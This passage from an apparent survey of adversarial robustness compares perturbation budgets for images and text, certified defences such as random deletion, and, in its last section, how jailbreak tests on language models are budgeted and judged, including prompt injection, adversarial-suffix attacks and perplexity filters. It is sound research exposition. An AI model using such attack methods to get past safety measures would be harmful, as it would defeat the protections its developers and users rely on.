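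Following the gradient, the standard method for Linf and L2, worked much worse than trying ten random combinations of angle and shifts. The gradient attack left the CIFAR-10 network with 62.7% accuracy, while the random attack left it with 20.1%. The model's error rises and falls many times as the angle and shifts vary, so a gradient search gets stuck on a low peak or a flat stretch. The random attack is also much easier to carry out, since it needs only the model's outputs and not its weights.

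Defending against these changes is easier than defending against pixel changes. Engstrom and colleagues trained models on the worst of ten random transformations of each picture, and at test time took a majority vote over the predictions for several transformed copies. Accuracy under the full grid rose to 98% on MNIST, 82% on CIFAR-10 and 56% on ImageNet.

### Whether Linf training helps

For artificial data, resistance to Linf changes can provably conflict with resistance to shifts and rotations. In trained networks, the effect of Linf training depends on the dataset and on whether the edit is optimised. The first two rows of this table come from Engstrom and colleagues, and the other two from Kaufmann and colleagues, who averaged accuracy over eight attacks that neither network had trained on.

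| Test | Undefended network | Linf-trained network |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, worst rotation and shift | 26.0% | 1.2% |
| CIFAR-10, worst rotation and shift | 2.8% | 6.0% |
| ImageNet, eight attacks, optimised settings | 1.6% | 10.0% |
| ImageNet, eight attacks, random settings | 55.2% | 40.6% |

On MNIST, the Linf-trained network's lower accuracy comes from the shifts. Both networks were about 71% or 72% accurate under rotations alone, but under shifts alone the undefended network was 89.8% accurate and the Linf-trained one 34.1%.

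The ImageNet rows show that a defence can improve accuracy against an attacker but reduce it in ordinary bad conditions. Both tests use the same edits, including snow, warping and pixelation, but the attacker chooses the settings in one and they are random in the other. Part of the loss under random settings comes from lower accuracy in general, since the Linf-trained network classified only 54.5% of unaltered pictures correctly, compared with 76.1% for the undefended one. Someone worried about an attacker would therefore choose the Linf-trained network, although its 10% accuracy under attack gives little protection, while someone worried about real snow would choose the undefended one.

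L2 training did better than Linf training, with 13.9% under the optimised attacks. Increasing the Linf training radius isn't a remedy either. In the original version of *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) trained networks at a range of radii and tested them on six unforeseen attacks. They scored each network relative to the accuracy that training against the attack itself would give. The average score rose from 14.0 without adversarial training to 42.3 with Linf training at 4/255, then fell to 31.8 at 32/255. Between those two radii, the score against Linf attacks rose from 72.1 to 88.1. A developer who tracked only the Linf score would have kept increasing the radius after average robustness to the unforeseen attacks had started to fall.

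Kaufmann and colleagues also checked whether the eight attacks preserve labels. People chose the right label for 95.4% of unaltered pictures and 91.2% of attacked ones. They did worst on an attack that imitates a glitching screen, labeling 80.2% of the pictures correctly and calling 16.0% too corrupted or ambiguous. Premise 1 therefore holds fairly well for this benchmark, and label changes can't explain why models score so low.

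The ranking at the top is less certain. DINOv2, a large network trained on unlabeled images without adversarial training, has the highest score listed in the main results, 27.7%. It also appeared to keep 15.3% accuracy under Linf changes of 4/255, but a stronger attack reduced that to 0.0%. The same attack lowered an Linf-trained network's accuracy only from 38.9% to 33.8%. The eight unforeseen attacks use the same kind of gradient search as the weaker Linf attack, so they may also overestimate DINOv2's robustness.

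### A distance taken from a network

All these budgets require someone to list the edits in advance. A learned perceptual distance is meant to cover all the edits with a single measure by estimating how different two pictures look. The best-known one, LPIPS (Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity), compares a neural network's internal activations for the two pictures.

Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, turned LPIPS into a budget. Their version runs both pictures through an image classifier, such as AlexNet, and records the activations, the numbers that several of its layers produce. At each position in a layer, it rescales the activations to a length of 1, so that only their pattern counts. It then divides by the square root of the number of positions, so that large layers don't dominate, and joins everything into one long list φ(x). The distance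 is the straight-line distance between the two lists:

$$d(x,x')=\|\varphi(x)-\varphi(x')\|_2$$

This distance is still an L2 norm, but it measures changes in the network's activations. The original LPIPS also gave the activations weights learned from human judgements. Laidlaw and colleagues left out the weights because the distance works well without them.

The allowed set has a complicated shape, so they had to design new attacks. Perceptual projected gradient descent (PPGD) is the usual gradient search with each step measured in LPIPS distance. The Lagrangian perceptual attack (LPA) allows the picture to leave the set during the search but charges a penalty for it:

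$$\max_{x'}\;L(f(x'),y)-\lambda\max\big(0,\;d(x,x')-\varepsilon\big)$$

Here L is the highest score of any wrong label minus the score of the right one. The attack starts with a small λ and multiplies it by ten whenever the result is outside the set. Perceptual adversarial training uses a faster version of LPA to generate its training pictures.

To test whether LPIPS matches what people see, Laidlaw and colleagues collected about 14,000 online judgements of 2,800 pairs of pictures. Each person saw one picture for a second, a blank screen for a quarter of a second, and the other picture for a second, then said whether the two were the same. The pairs came from seven attacks at three strengths each: Linf, L2, JPEG, warping, recolouring, PPGD and LPA. An attack's average LPIPS distance, computed with AlexNet, had a correlation of 0.94 with the share of pairs that people called different. Even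 LPIPS computed with an untrained network matched people's judgements better than L2 distance did.

The 0.94 figure applies to averages over many pictures, so LPIPS may still be badly wrong about a particular picture, and an attacker needs only one such picture.

Perceptual training did improve robustness to attacks that the network had not seen. This table shows the percentage of pictures classified correctly on 100 classes of ImageNet, where an undefended network fell from 89.1% to 2.4% or less under every attack:

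| Training | Unaltered | Linf | L2 | JPEG | Warping | Recolouring | All five | LPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linf | 81.7 | 55.7 | 3.7 | 10.8 | 4.6 | 37.5 | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| L2 | 75.3 | 46.1 | 41.0 | 56.6 | 22.8 | 31.2 | 12.3 | 0.5 |
| Perceptual | 72.6 | 45.0 | 37.7 | 53.0 | 51.3 | 45.1 | 32.5 | 2.4 |

The perceptually trained network classified 32.5% of pictures correctly under all five attacks without training on any of them. Networks trained against a single attack still did better on that attack, and perceptual training also lowered accuracy on unaltered pictures. On CIFAR-10, perceptual training reached 27.8% under four attacks, compared with 21.4% for a network trained on the most damaging of the four. That network took about four times as long to train.

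Some of that gain comes from a larger budget. On CIFAR-10, perceptual training gave higher accuracy against warping than training on warping did (64.5% versus 53.9%). But when Laidlaw and colleagues doubled the radius used in warping training, the network trained that way reached 76.1%. The fast attack used in perceptual training also sometimes exceeds its stated LPIPS radius. For one network, forcing the attack to stay within the radius lowered accuracy under all four attacks from 21.9% to 5.8%. The radius therefore matters as much for LPIPS as for a pixel norm, and comparing two models at "LPIPS 0.5" means little unless both training attacks stayed within that limit.

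LPA itself still defeats these networks almost completely. People saw no difference in about 73% of its pairs at the radius in the table, so changes in the true label can't explain most of the failures.

### When the distance itself can be attacked

Since a neural network computes LPIPS, an attacker could look for a picture that differs visibly from the original but has nearly the same activations. The budget would wrongly include this picture, and its label might have changed. An invisible change could also alter the activations so much that the budget wrongly excludes it.

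The human study offers weak evidence of the first problem. With the same LPIPS limit of 0.5, people called 9% of PPGD's pairs different, but 27% of LPA's. This could be because LPA, the stronger attack, found changes that LPIPS underestimates, though PPGD may also not have used the full limit.

However, LPIPS did not break down under attack, since PPGD and LPA both optimise directly against it and the correlation of 0.94 includes their pictures. A tester can also compute LPIPS with a fixed network separate from the one being tested, which prevents a model from looking robust because its own activations distort the distance. Laidlaw and colleagues used AlexNet for this in all their main tests. Other researchers have since designed perceptual distances that are harder to manipulate, including one with provable guarantees.

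This reply is good enough for a test in which people also inspect the altered pictures. It doesn't show that LPIPS is a safe definition of "looks the same", because a stronger attack than LPA might find larger errors. A proof that a distance is stable wouldn't be enough either, since a stable distance can still differ from human judgment. The lemma that a perfect distance is as hard to build as a perfect classifier applies to learned distances too.

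### Scoring a change by its direction

A 2025 conference paper by Muthukumar, Pal and colleagues, in *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Image Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality*, takes a different approach that needs no network. Their measure, Projected Displacement, asks how far a change moves a picture towards pictures of other classes. For a picture x and a change δ, it is

$$d_{PD}(x,\delta)=\max_{\tilde x}\frac{\max(\langle\delta,u\rangle,0)}{\beta\,\|\tilde x-x\|_2},\qquad u=\frac{\tilde x-x}{\|\tilde x-x\|_2}$$

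Here x̃ ranges over training pictures from other classes, and u is the direction from x to x̃. ⟨δ,u⟩ is the distance that δ covers in that direction, and movement away from x̃ counts as zero. β is usually ½, so a score of 1 means that δ covers half the distance to a picture from another class.

Suppose each picture consisted of just two pixel values, with x at (0, 0) and pictures of other classes at (4, 0) and (0, 20). The halfway points are then 2 from x in the first direction and 10 in the second.

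| Change | L2 length | Projected Displacement |
|---|---|---|
| (3, 0) | 3 | 3/2 = 1.5 |
| (0, 8) | 8 | 8/10 = 0.8 |
| (−6, 0) | 6 | 0 |

With a limit of 1, the budget excludes the shortest change and allows the two longer ones. No Lp norm can do this, because a norm also gives δ and −δ the same size.

The exact form of the measure replaces β‖x̃ − x‖ with the distance to the true class boundary and counts every direction that eventually changes the label. Muthukumar and colleagues prove that a perfect classifier is then robust to every change with a score of up to 1, so a classifier never has to give a wrong answer to count as robust within that budget. But nobody can compute the exact form, because the true boundaries are unknown. The practical version uses 50 pictures from each of the other classes, which gives 49,950 directions per picture on ImageNet. The guarantee doesn't apply to this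 version, which can miss a dangerous direction that none of those pictures represents.

In one example, four changes to a photograph of a rose hip all had an Linf size of 240/255. On the measure, stronger colour saturation scored 0.38, noise 0.82, motion blur 1.30 and a change into another class 3.16. The order is sensible, although a limit of 1 would wrongly exclude the blur. Across 5,000 ImageNet pictures and 150 common corruptions, many kinds of blur and noise scored low despite their large Linf size, while severe fog, frost and snow tended to score high. The measure separated these corruptions from label-changing ones about as well as DreamSim, a learned distance tuned on human judgements.

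However, the label-changing examples in this comparison were easy. Each replaced the whole picture with one from another class, which is the kind of movement the formula measures. A harder test would use small edits that change the label, such as the pineapple pasted over the goldfinch.

The measure can also take a mask that marks the object. Using the mask lowered the score from 1.4 to 0 when a change affected only the background, and raised it from 0.68 to 1.78 when a change affected only the object. Another version accounts for how closely related two classes are, so that confusing two breeds of dog counts differently from confusing a dog with a fire engine.

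Muthukumar and colleagues then retested six leading defended ImageNet models. They attacked each within an Linf radius of 16/255 and moved the resulting images into the Projected Displacement set. The top model's accuracy rose from 25% to 32%. The last-placed model's accuracy rose from 4% to 17%, overtaking a model that rose from 5% to 13%.

Some rise is guaranteed because the second budget only removes options from the attacker. The size of the rise is doubtful, though, because the attack's search did not account for the second budget. Trimming a perturbation after the search can ruin an attack, as it did for the clipped L1 attacks of Shirian and colleagues. The change in ranking might disappear under an attack designed for both budgets. The test also covered only perturbations within 16/255, so it left out the large, harmless changes that motivated the measure.

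### Harder to search, certify and repeat

Three settings for rotation and shift are few enough to search almost completely. *Invariance-inducing regularization using worst-case transformations suffices to boost accuracy and spatial robustness* (2019) compared a grid like the one above with a grid of 7,500 combinations and found accuracy only slightly lower on the second. Budgets with thousands of settings can't be searched this thoroughly. On the eight ImageNet attacks, 1,000 random tries per picture left accuracy at 74.1%, while the gradient search reduced it to 7.2%. Testers therefore have to rely on the gradient again and risk overestimating a model's robustness, as they did with DINOv2.

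A learned distance makes even the limit hard to enforce. Moving a picture back inside an Linf budget only requires clipping each value. With LPIPS, an attack can only approximate the nearest allowed picture, and the choice of approximation affects the measured accuracy. At the same radius, PPGD reduced one perceptually trained network's accuracy to 45.2% with one approximation and 28.7% with another. Certifying robustness is also harder, because the argument behind randomized smoothing with Gaussian noise depends on L2 distance between pictures and doesn't carry over to a distance between activations. Projected Displacement is easier to handle in this respect because its allowed set is convex and has flat sides.

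The budget closest to meaning sets no limit on distance from an original picture. In *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples*, Brown, Carlini and colleagues (2018) proposed a contest in which models must tell birds from bicycles. Attackers get each model's full code and weights and may submit any picture. A model may abstain, but it must correctly classify at least 80% of a private set of ordinary pictures. It loses if it gives a confident wrong answer to even one picture that every human judge labels the same way. The first model to go 90 days without losing would win half the prize money.

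This design checks premise 1 for every winning picture instead of assuming it. Because a panel of people has to judge each attack, Brown and colleagues planned to limit teams to ten submissions a day. The result would be a pass or a fail, and it would depend on who took part and how hard they tried. Another group of attackers might break the winning model after the 90 days end.

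## Edit distance and word swaps in text

A text classifier assigns a passage a label, such as "spam" for an email or "positive" for a film review. The attacker wants a wrong label on an altered passage that people would still label as before, so premise 1 matters as much here as it does for photographs. The Lp norms are of little use for text, though, because an attacker can't change a word by 8/255, and one extra word at the start shifts every later word out of line with the original. Researchers have mostly used two other budgets. One limits the number of edits, and the other limits how much a replacement word may differ in meaning from the original.

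### Counting edits

The edit distance between two texts, also known as Levenshtein distance, is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one into the other. Abad Rocamora, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models*, compute it from the left. Let s and t be the first characters of texts S and T, and let S′ and T′ be what remains without them. Then

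$$d(S,T)=\begin{cases}d(S',T') & \text{if } s=t\\ 1+\min\{\,d(S',T),\;d(S,T'),\;d(S',T')\,\} & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The three options in the minimum are a deletion, an insertion and a substitution. If one text is empty, the distance is the length of the other.

The edit distance between "Hello" and "Haloo" is 2. The H matches, which leaves "ello" and "aloo". Deleting the e leaves "llo" and "aloo", which are 2 edits apart. Inserting an a leaves "ello" and "loo", also 2 apart. Substituting a for e is the best first edit because it leaves "llo" and "loo", which are 1 apart, so the substitution and the remaining edit add up to 2.

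The same formula works for words or tokens, but the choice of unit changes which edits count as small. This table compares three rewrites of "The film was good". The tokens come from RoBERTa, a 2019 language model. Each word of the original is one token. The misspelling "filn" is not in RoBERTa's vocabulary, so the tokenizer must split it into at least two pieces. To get the score in the last column, *Verifying the Robustness of Automatic Credibility Assessment* (2023) divides the character distance by the length of the longer text and subtracts the result from 1.

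| Rewrite | Characters | Words | Tokens | Similarity score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The filn was good | 1 | 1 | at least 2 | 0.94 |
| The film was not good | 4 | 1 | 1 | 0.81 |
| A great movie | 14 | 4 | 4 | 0.18 |

The typo and the "not" are the same size when measured in words, but only the "not" reverses the review. The typo is the larger change when measured in tokens. The paraphrase keeps the label but is the largest change in every unit, so any radius that allows it also allows the "not". Tramèr and colleagues found the same problem with the goldfinch and the pineapple.

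Edit distance also doesn't measure how visible a change is to a reader. *On the Ability of LLMs to Handle Character-Level Perturbations* (2025) tests language models on text with invisible control characters inserted between the visible ones, which breaks words into many tokens. Doing this throughout "The film was good" takes 16 insertions, more edits than the paraphrase needs, but the sentence looks the same on screen.

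The same percentage budget can damage text by different amounts depending on whether it applies to characters, words or tokens. *How Perturbations Propagate* (2026) changes all three at matching rates. If each character has a 10% chance of replacement, about 41% of five-letter words (1 − 0.9⁵) are damaged, compared with 10% when whole words are replaced at the same rate.

### Swapping words for synonyms

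A synonym budget limits each replacement instead of counting them. It relies on word embeddings, lists of numbers that a program learns for each word so that words with similar uses get similar lists. If u and v are the embeddings of the old and new words, the attacker may make the swap only if their cosine similarity reaches a threshold τ:

$$\frac{u\cdot v}{\|u\|_2\,\|v\|_2}\ge\tau$$

A word-swap budget allows only replacements, so it rules out inserting "not", but it may let the attacker replace many words, which a tight edit budget would forbid. Antonyms often have similar embeddings because words like "good" and "bad" occur in the same kinds of sentence, so attacks tend to use embeddings adjusted to push antonyms apart. Some attacks also apply a second threshold to the whole passage, using a network that turns a sentence into one list of numbers.

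Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, checked whether two leading swap attacks, TextFooler and GeneticAttack, met their stated aims of preserving meaning and grammar and not looking suspicious. TextFooler had changed the description of a film from a "riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" to a "baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike". People rated whether the altered texts kept the original meaning on a scale from 1 to 5, where 4 meant "agree". TextFooler averaged 3.28 and GeneticAttack 2.70. A grammar checker found more errors in the altered text than in the original for 50% of TextFooler's texts and 32% of GeneticAttack's. Judges shown real sentences and sentences altered by TextFooler told them apart 69.2% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

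Morris and colleagues then kept TextFooler's search but enforced its aims more strictly. They used human ratings to set new thresholds of 0.9 for word similarity and 0.98 for sentence similarity, and rejected any swap that added a grammatical error. The average meaning rating rose to about 4, and the judges' accuracy fell to 58.8%. The attack's success against BERT, a widely used language model of the time, fell steeply on all five datasets:

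| Dataset | Task | Original limits | Stricter limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | Sentiment of long film reviews | 85.0% | 13.9% |
| Yelp | Sentiment of business reviews | 93.2% | 5.3% |
| Movie Review | Sentiment of single sentences | 86.6% | 10.6% |
| SNLI | Whether one sentence follows from another | 94.5% | 7.2% |
| MNLI | The same, on more varied text | 95.1% | 14.8% |

The word threshold caused most of the fall in the success rate. Removing the threshold brought the rate back up to between 52.9% and 87.1%, while removing the grammar check raised it by less than two percentage points.

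The limits also affected which attack looked stronger. TextFooler's published success rate was higher than GeneticAttack's, but its limits were looser. When Morris and colleagues gave both searches the same limits on the Movie Review data, GeneticAttack's search succeeded more often, at 95.0% versus 91.1% under the loose limits and 12.0% versus 10.6% under the strict ones. It used about 4,400 queries per text under the strict limits, compared with 27 for TextFooler's search. Because a far more thorough search found few extra successes, it is less likely that the low success rates under the strict limits are merely due to a weak search.

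### Whether people still give the old label

A text can lose some of its meaning without changing its label. *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2023) tested whether people still give altered texts their original label. The study ran nine word-swap attacks on sentiment classifiers and showed 378 people the altered texts that fooled the classifiers, mixed with unaltered texts. All the texts were at most 50 words long. People gave the original label to 71.86% of the altered texts and 88.78% of the unaltered ones, so the alterations lowered agreement with the original label by about 17 percentage points.

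People gave the original label to only 55.4% of the texts from BAE and CLARE, two attacks that use a language model to suggest words that fit the context. Such words can easily have the opposite meaning. People gave the original label to 85.9% of the texts from TextFooler, which was not significantly different from the rate for unaltered text. Premise 1 therefore holds fairly well for TextFooler, although Morris and colleagues found that the attack often changed the meaning. Their strict limits test a narrower claim, that the classifier withstands swaps that keep the whole meaning, and the low success rates support only that claim.

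These tasks have only two labels, so a person who rejects the original label agrees with the model's new one. The model was therefore right in some of the cases recorded as successful attacks, as with some of the CIFAR-10 pictures that Bartoldson and colleagues examined.

The number of altered words had no measurable effect on whether people still gave a text its original label, so capping that number would not have protected premise 1 in this study. Texts with more altered words did look less natural, however. Overall, people thought a computer had altered 60.33% of the attacked texts and 21.43% of the originals. Looking unnatural matters for a phishing email, which has to convince its reader, but much less where only a program reads the text.

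### Proofs for swaps and edits

Interval bounds, which researchers first applied to synonym swaps in 2019, cover every combination of allowed swaps in one calculation. Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher (2025), in *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance*, describe the steps. For each word, take the embeddings of the word and its listed synonyms, and record the lowest and highest value of each number. These ranges form a box that contains every allowed swap. Then pass the box through the network one layer at a time. If a layer has weights W and offsets b, with W⁺ and W⁻ as the positive and negative weights, inputs between l and u give outputs between

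$$W^{+}l+W^{-}u+b\quad\text{and}\quad W^{+}u+W^{-}l+b$$

Suppose each word's embedding is a single number, 0.8 for "good", 0.6 for "fine" and 0.5 for "decent". A layer that multiplies by −2 and adds 3 turns the range 0.5 to 0.8 into 1.4 to 2.0. If the right label's lowest possible final score is above every other label's highest, no combination of swaps can change the answer. With ten words and five choices for each, this check covers almost ten million texts.

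The box also contains points that match no real word, so the proof can fail for a text that is safe. If any word could replace any other, the box would contain every sentence of the same length and the proof would always fail, which is why the method needs short synonym lists. Because it also needs a fixed number of words, it can't cover insertions or deletions. Work on certificates for substitutions alone continues, for instance in *S-GBT* (2026).

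Random deletion covers all three kinds of edit. *RS-Del* (Huang, Marchant and colleagues, 2023) developed it for malware detection, where it certified 91% accuracy against edits to any 128 bytes of a program. *CERT-ED* (Huang, Marchant and colleagues, 2024) extended it to text with more than two possible labels. Its method is a form of randomized smoothing that deletes each word in each copy of the input with probability p, instead of adding noise.

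Deletion is enough because it can remove the attacker's work. Suppose an attacker substitutes r words. With probability pʳ, the method deletes all r of them, and what remains could equally have come from the original text. The attack can therefore change any label's share of the votes by at most 1 − pʳ. If the leading label has share μ₁ and the runner-up μ₂, the attack might lower the first and raise the second by that amount, so the answer is safe as long as μ₁ − μ₂ ≥ 2(1 − pʳ). Solving for r gives the certified radius:

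$$r=\left\lfloor \log_{p}\frac{2+\mu_2-\mu_1}{2}\right\rfloor$$

The same radius holds for any mixture of insertions, deletions and substitutions, with 95% confidence in these experiments. A unanimous vote gives the largest radius, which is 6 words when p is 0.9 and 13 when p is 0.95, regardless of the text's length. A larger p raises this maximum but leaves the classifier fewer words to work with. At 0.9, a 230-word email shrinks to about 23 words.

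This table gives the results in *CERT-ED*. The radius is the median over all test texts, and a text that the model misclassifies counts as 0.

| Task | Average words | Accuracy, undefended | Accuracy, certified model | Median radius in words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News topics | 38 | 94.8% | 93.3% | 2 |
| Film reviews (IMDB) | 231 | 93.5% | 88.3% | 2 |
| Spam | 228 | 98.0% | 97.8% | 6 |
| Unreliable news | 270 | 99.2% | 98.3% | 6 |
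| Satirical news | 385 | 94.2% | 92.1% | 8 |

Long texts can lose a larger share of their words than short ones and still be recognisable. *AdaptDel* (Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues, 2025) therefore raises the deletion rate with length. The average radius for spam rose from 5.0 words to 12.4, while accuracy fell by less than one percentage point. For film reviews, the radius rose only from 2.4 to 2.9.

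Lipschitz bounds give a certificate in characters. A Lipschitz constant G limits how much the model's margin, the right label's score minus a rival's, can change with one edit. If the margin is m, at least m/G edits are needed to bring it to zero. Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher bound G for a convolutional network, which slides small filters along the text, by multiplying one factor per layer:

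$$G=\|w_{y}-w_{y'}\|_{r}\;\Big(\prod_{i}M(K_i)\Big)\;M(E)$$

M(E) is the most that one character edit can change the embedded text. M(K_i) is the most that filter layer i can amplify a change. The first factor is the largest effect on the gap between the scores of labels y and y′. Edit distance isn't defined for the lists of numbers inside a network, so the proof uses an extension that adds up the sizes of the differences. During training, the LipsLev method divides each layer by its factor so that G is at most 1, which makes the certified radius at least the margin rounded down.

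Computing a certificate takes one pass through the network, which lasts about a hundredth of a second or less. Checking every one-character edit of a news item took about 29 seconds, since there can be more than 85,000 of them. But the guarantees are weak. On news topics, the best LipsLev model classified 74.8% of unaltered texts correctly, and it certified 38.8% of texts against one character edit and 13.9% against two. It still classified 46.5% correctly under a two-edit attack, so many texts without a certificate may be safe. According to Abad Rocamora and colleagues, the method doesn't cover modern language models because it has no bound on how an edit changes a tokenizer's output and because the networks have no finite Lipschitz constant.

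Many ordinary rewrites fall outside all these guarantees. Moving an eight-word sentence to another part of an email can take 16 word edits (eight deletions and eight insertions). Adding a ten-word greeting takes ten, and paraphrasing a paragraph usually takes dozens. Each misspelt word counts as one edit, so spelling mistakes in seven words exceed the median radius of 6 for spam.

A radius of one word around "The film was good" includes "The film was not good". A model certified at that radius must call both reviews positive, so the certificate guarantees a wrong answer on the second, as it did for the relabelled digits. *CERT-ED* acknowledges that a few edits can change the right answer in some tasks, such as sentiment classification, where it may depend on a single adjective. This probably also explains why the median radius is 2 for film reviews but 6 for spam emails of about the same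 length.

### Which defence leads

The strongest character attack in these studies is Charmer, by Abad Rocamora, Wu and colleagues. It puts a test character at each position and picks the 20 positions where this most disrupts the model's prediction. It then tries every character at those positions, keeps the most damaging edit, and repeats. Against BERT on short film reviews, Charmer succeeded every time with an average of 1.5 character edits, while TextFooler succeeded 95.2% of the time and changed about 17 characters.

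They also trained BERT against each kind of attack. The character attack in this table could make one edit:

| Training | Accuracy | Character attack succeeds | Word-swap attack succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 92.4% | 64.0% | 95.2% |
| Against character edits | 87.2% | 20.3% | 95.2% |
| Against word swaps | 80.9% | 67.3% | 71.4% |

Each kind of training helped only against its own attack, a pattern similar to the one for pixel changes and Linf changes to images. The rise from 64.0% to 67.3% is within the variation between training runs, so it is weak evidence that training against swaps makes character robustness worse.

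How well a spelling corrector or similar filter defends against typos depends on the rules for the attacker. One such defence, which maps similar spellings to the same code, held the Charmer attack to a 0.96% success rate when the attacker had to leave the first and last letters of words alone, avoid short words, edit each word at most once and use only lowercase English letters. Dropping only the lowercase rule raised the success rate to 98.09%. Abad Rocamora, Wu and colleagues point out that real attackers could simply add or remove a space.

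Random deletion carries over better, probably because deleting a word removes a typo and a swap equally well. *AdaptDel* compares it with random masking, which hides words instead of deleting them, and with FreeLB, a form of adversarial training that makes small changes to the embeddings. This table shows accuracy on 200 film reviews after three attacks:

| Defence | Unaltered | Word swaps (BERT-Attack) | Character edits (DeepWordBug) | Swaps, insertions and deletions (CLARE) |
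|---|---|---|---|---|
| FreeLB | 94% | 6.0% | 48.5% | 73.5% |
| Random deletion (CERT-ED) | about 87% | 58.0% | 54.0% | 67.5% |
| Random masking | about 88% | 53.5% | 49.5% | 68.0% |

A tester who used only CLARE would choose FreeLB, which almost completely fails against BERT-Attack. The CLARE column is also the least trustworthy, since people in Dyrmishi and colleagues' study gave the original label to just over half of CLARE's texts. The character scores are probably too high, because DeepWordBug is a weaker attack than Charmer.

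Time limits can also distort such comparisons. In the earlier tests in *CERT-ED*, random masking scored 77.3% against CLARE on short news items and random deletion scored 67.9%, although only random deletion has a certificate for insertions. Each attack had ten minutes, and the deletion model runs faster, so CLARE made an average of 8,891 queries against it and 4,253 against the masking model.

### Language models as classifiers

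Most of these results concern BERT and similar models, which are small and old by current standards. Abad Rocamora, Wu and colleagues tested a larger model, Llama 2-Chat, which has 7 billion weights and dates from 2023, by prompting it to choose a label. On short film reviews, a faster version of Charmer succeeded 95.5% of the time with an average of 2.6 character edits, compared with 85.8% and 20.9 edits for TextFooler. On a task about whether a sentence answers a question, the success rates were 93.5% for Charmer and 64.0% for TextFooler. Llama 2-Chat was vulnerable despite being much larger than BERT, but we can't tell from these figures how a model from 2026 would do.

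Later work suggests the opposite order for programming tasks. *Adversarial Attack Classification and Robustness Testing for Large Language Models for Code* (2025) finds language models moderately resilient to character changes and most vulnerable to word changes. It explains this partly by noting that word changes can significantly alter the meaning of the code. If they do, the right answer may change too, so some apparent failures may not be mistakes. Charmer also searches for the most damaging character, so a model that copes with ordinary typos may still fail against it.

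Random deletion needs only the model's answers, so it could in principle provide certificates for a large model. *CERT-ED* and *AdaptDel* used 5,000 answers per text, 1,000 to choose the label and 4,000 to estimate the radius. Both also trained the classifier on texts with most of the words missing, and a model without that training would probably get smaller radii.

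## Token edits, fluency and attempts in jailbreak tests

Testers judge a jailbreak by the model's answer, so the attacker has no original text to stay close to. Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023) add in *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* that the change can be easy to see and the added text can be longer than the request.

Jailbreak tests therefore replace Premise 1 with the assumptions that a model should refuse the test requests and that the judge (often another language model) can recognise a harmful answer. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) examined 160 "harmful" requests from an earlier comparison of jailbreaks. One asked for tips on using adult dating apps. Only one of the ten requests about political activities clearly broke OpenAI's rules.

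The choice of judge can matter even more. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) tested eight attacks on three small open models with 50 requests. Translating requests into rare languages succeeded 96.0% of the time according to a judge that looked only for refusal phrases, and 2.7% of the time according to a language model that scored how specific and convincing each answer was. It ranked first of the eight attacks under the first judge and last under the second. Of the 50 answers checked from one model, 31 were only translations of the request back into English.

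A limit on length reflects a real constraint when the attacker writes only part of what the model reads. In a prompt injection, the attacker hides an instruction in something that an AI agent processes for someone else, such as a web page or an email. If the attacker can only fill in a product review or a calendar title, the instruction has to fit within that field's length limit. Someone typing into a chat window is limited only by the longest input the service accepts, so a limit of 20 added tokens is the tester's choice.

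### Added tokens and shifted embeddings

For a request P, the simplest token budget allows every prompt P + α in which the added text α has at most l tokens. This limit is easy to measure and reproduce, and it makes proofs possible. The search space is still large, since Llama 2's vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about 10⁹⁰ ways to fill 20 places. The budget doesn't distinguish gibberish from plain English, and it excludes long templates that anyone can copy and paste, as well as attacks that rewrite the whole request.

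That many combinations are too expensive to search during adversarial training. *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* (2024) therefore uses a budget on token embeddings. The attacker may replace the embedding E(xᵢ) of each token with

$$E(x_i)+\delta_i,\qquad \|\delta_i\|_p\le\varepsilon$$

Perturbing token embeddings instead of the tokens themselves allows the use of Lp norms and the gradient methods that work on images, so adversarial training takes much less compute. But most points within the allowed radius don't correspond to any token, so nobody can type them. The radius is also hard to compare between models, because each has its own embedding space. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Large Language Models* (2023) notes that, for the same reason, these perturbations don't transfer directly from one model to another.

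Someone who has downloaded an open model can change its embeddings but has no reason to stay within ε. A chat user cannot edit embeddings directly, so the budget does not limit either attacker in practice. It is useful in training, where bounded embedding attacks can replace text attacks and take less compute, but this usefulness depends on whether the resulting robustness carries over to attacks made of real text.

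### A limit on unlikely text

Perplexity measures how unlikely a text is, so a limit on it excludes gibberish but still allows rewritten requests. Some providers might run such a filter, in which case attackers would face this limit in practice. Earlier filters usually computed perplexity with a language model, so the same text could pass with one model and fail with another.

Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues (2025), in *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks*, used a much simpler model that only counts pairs of neighbouring tokens. They built it from a trillion tokens of web pages, books, scientific papers, code and Reddit posts. The probability P(wₙ | wₙ₋₁) is the share of times that token wₙ follows wₙ₋₁ in this collection, after adding 1 to every count so that unseen pairs don't get a probability of zero. For any eight tokens in a row, the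 perplexity is

$$\mathrm{PPL}(w_1,\dots,w_8)=\left(\prod_{n=2}^{8}\frac{1}{P(w_n\mid w_{n-1})}\right)^{1/7}$$

If each of the seven pairs has a probability of 1 in 1,000, the perplexity is 1,000. If one of them instead has a probability of 1 in a billion, the perplexity rises to about 7,200. A prompt passes the filter if every run of eight tokens has a perplexity below 38,276, a threshold chosen so that 99.9% of natural text passes. This threshold is very lenient, because a model that assigned equal probability to all 32,000 tokens would give any text a perplexity of 32,000. The filter therefore stops only runs made up largely of pairs that hardly ever occur.

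Boreiko and colleagues tested five attacks on ten open models with 300 harmful requests. The attacker could send one message, and every model had the same safety instructions. Two of the attacks, PRS and GCG, add tokens that often look like gibberish. The other three try to produce text that reads naturally. The team ran each attack as published, and then in a version that searched only among prompts that pass the filter. The table gives average success rates:

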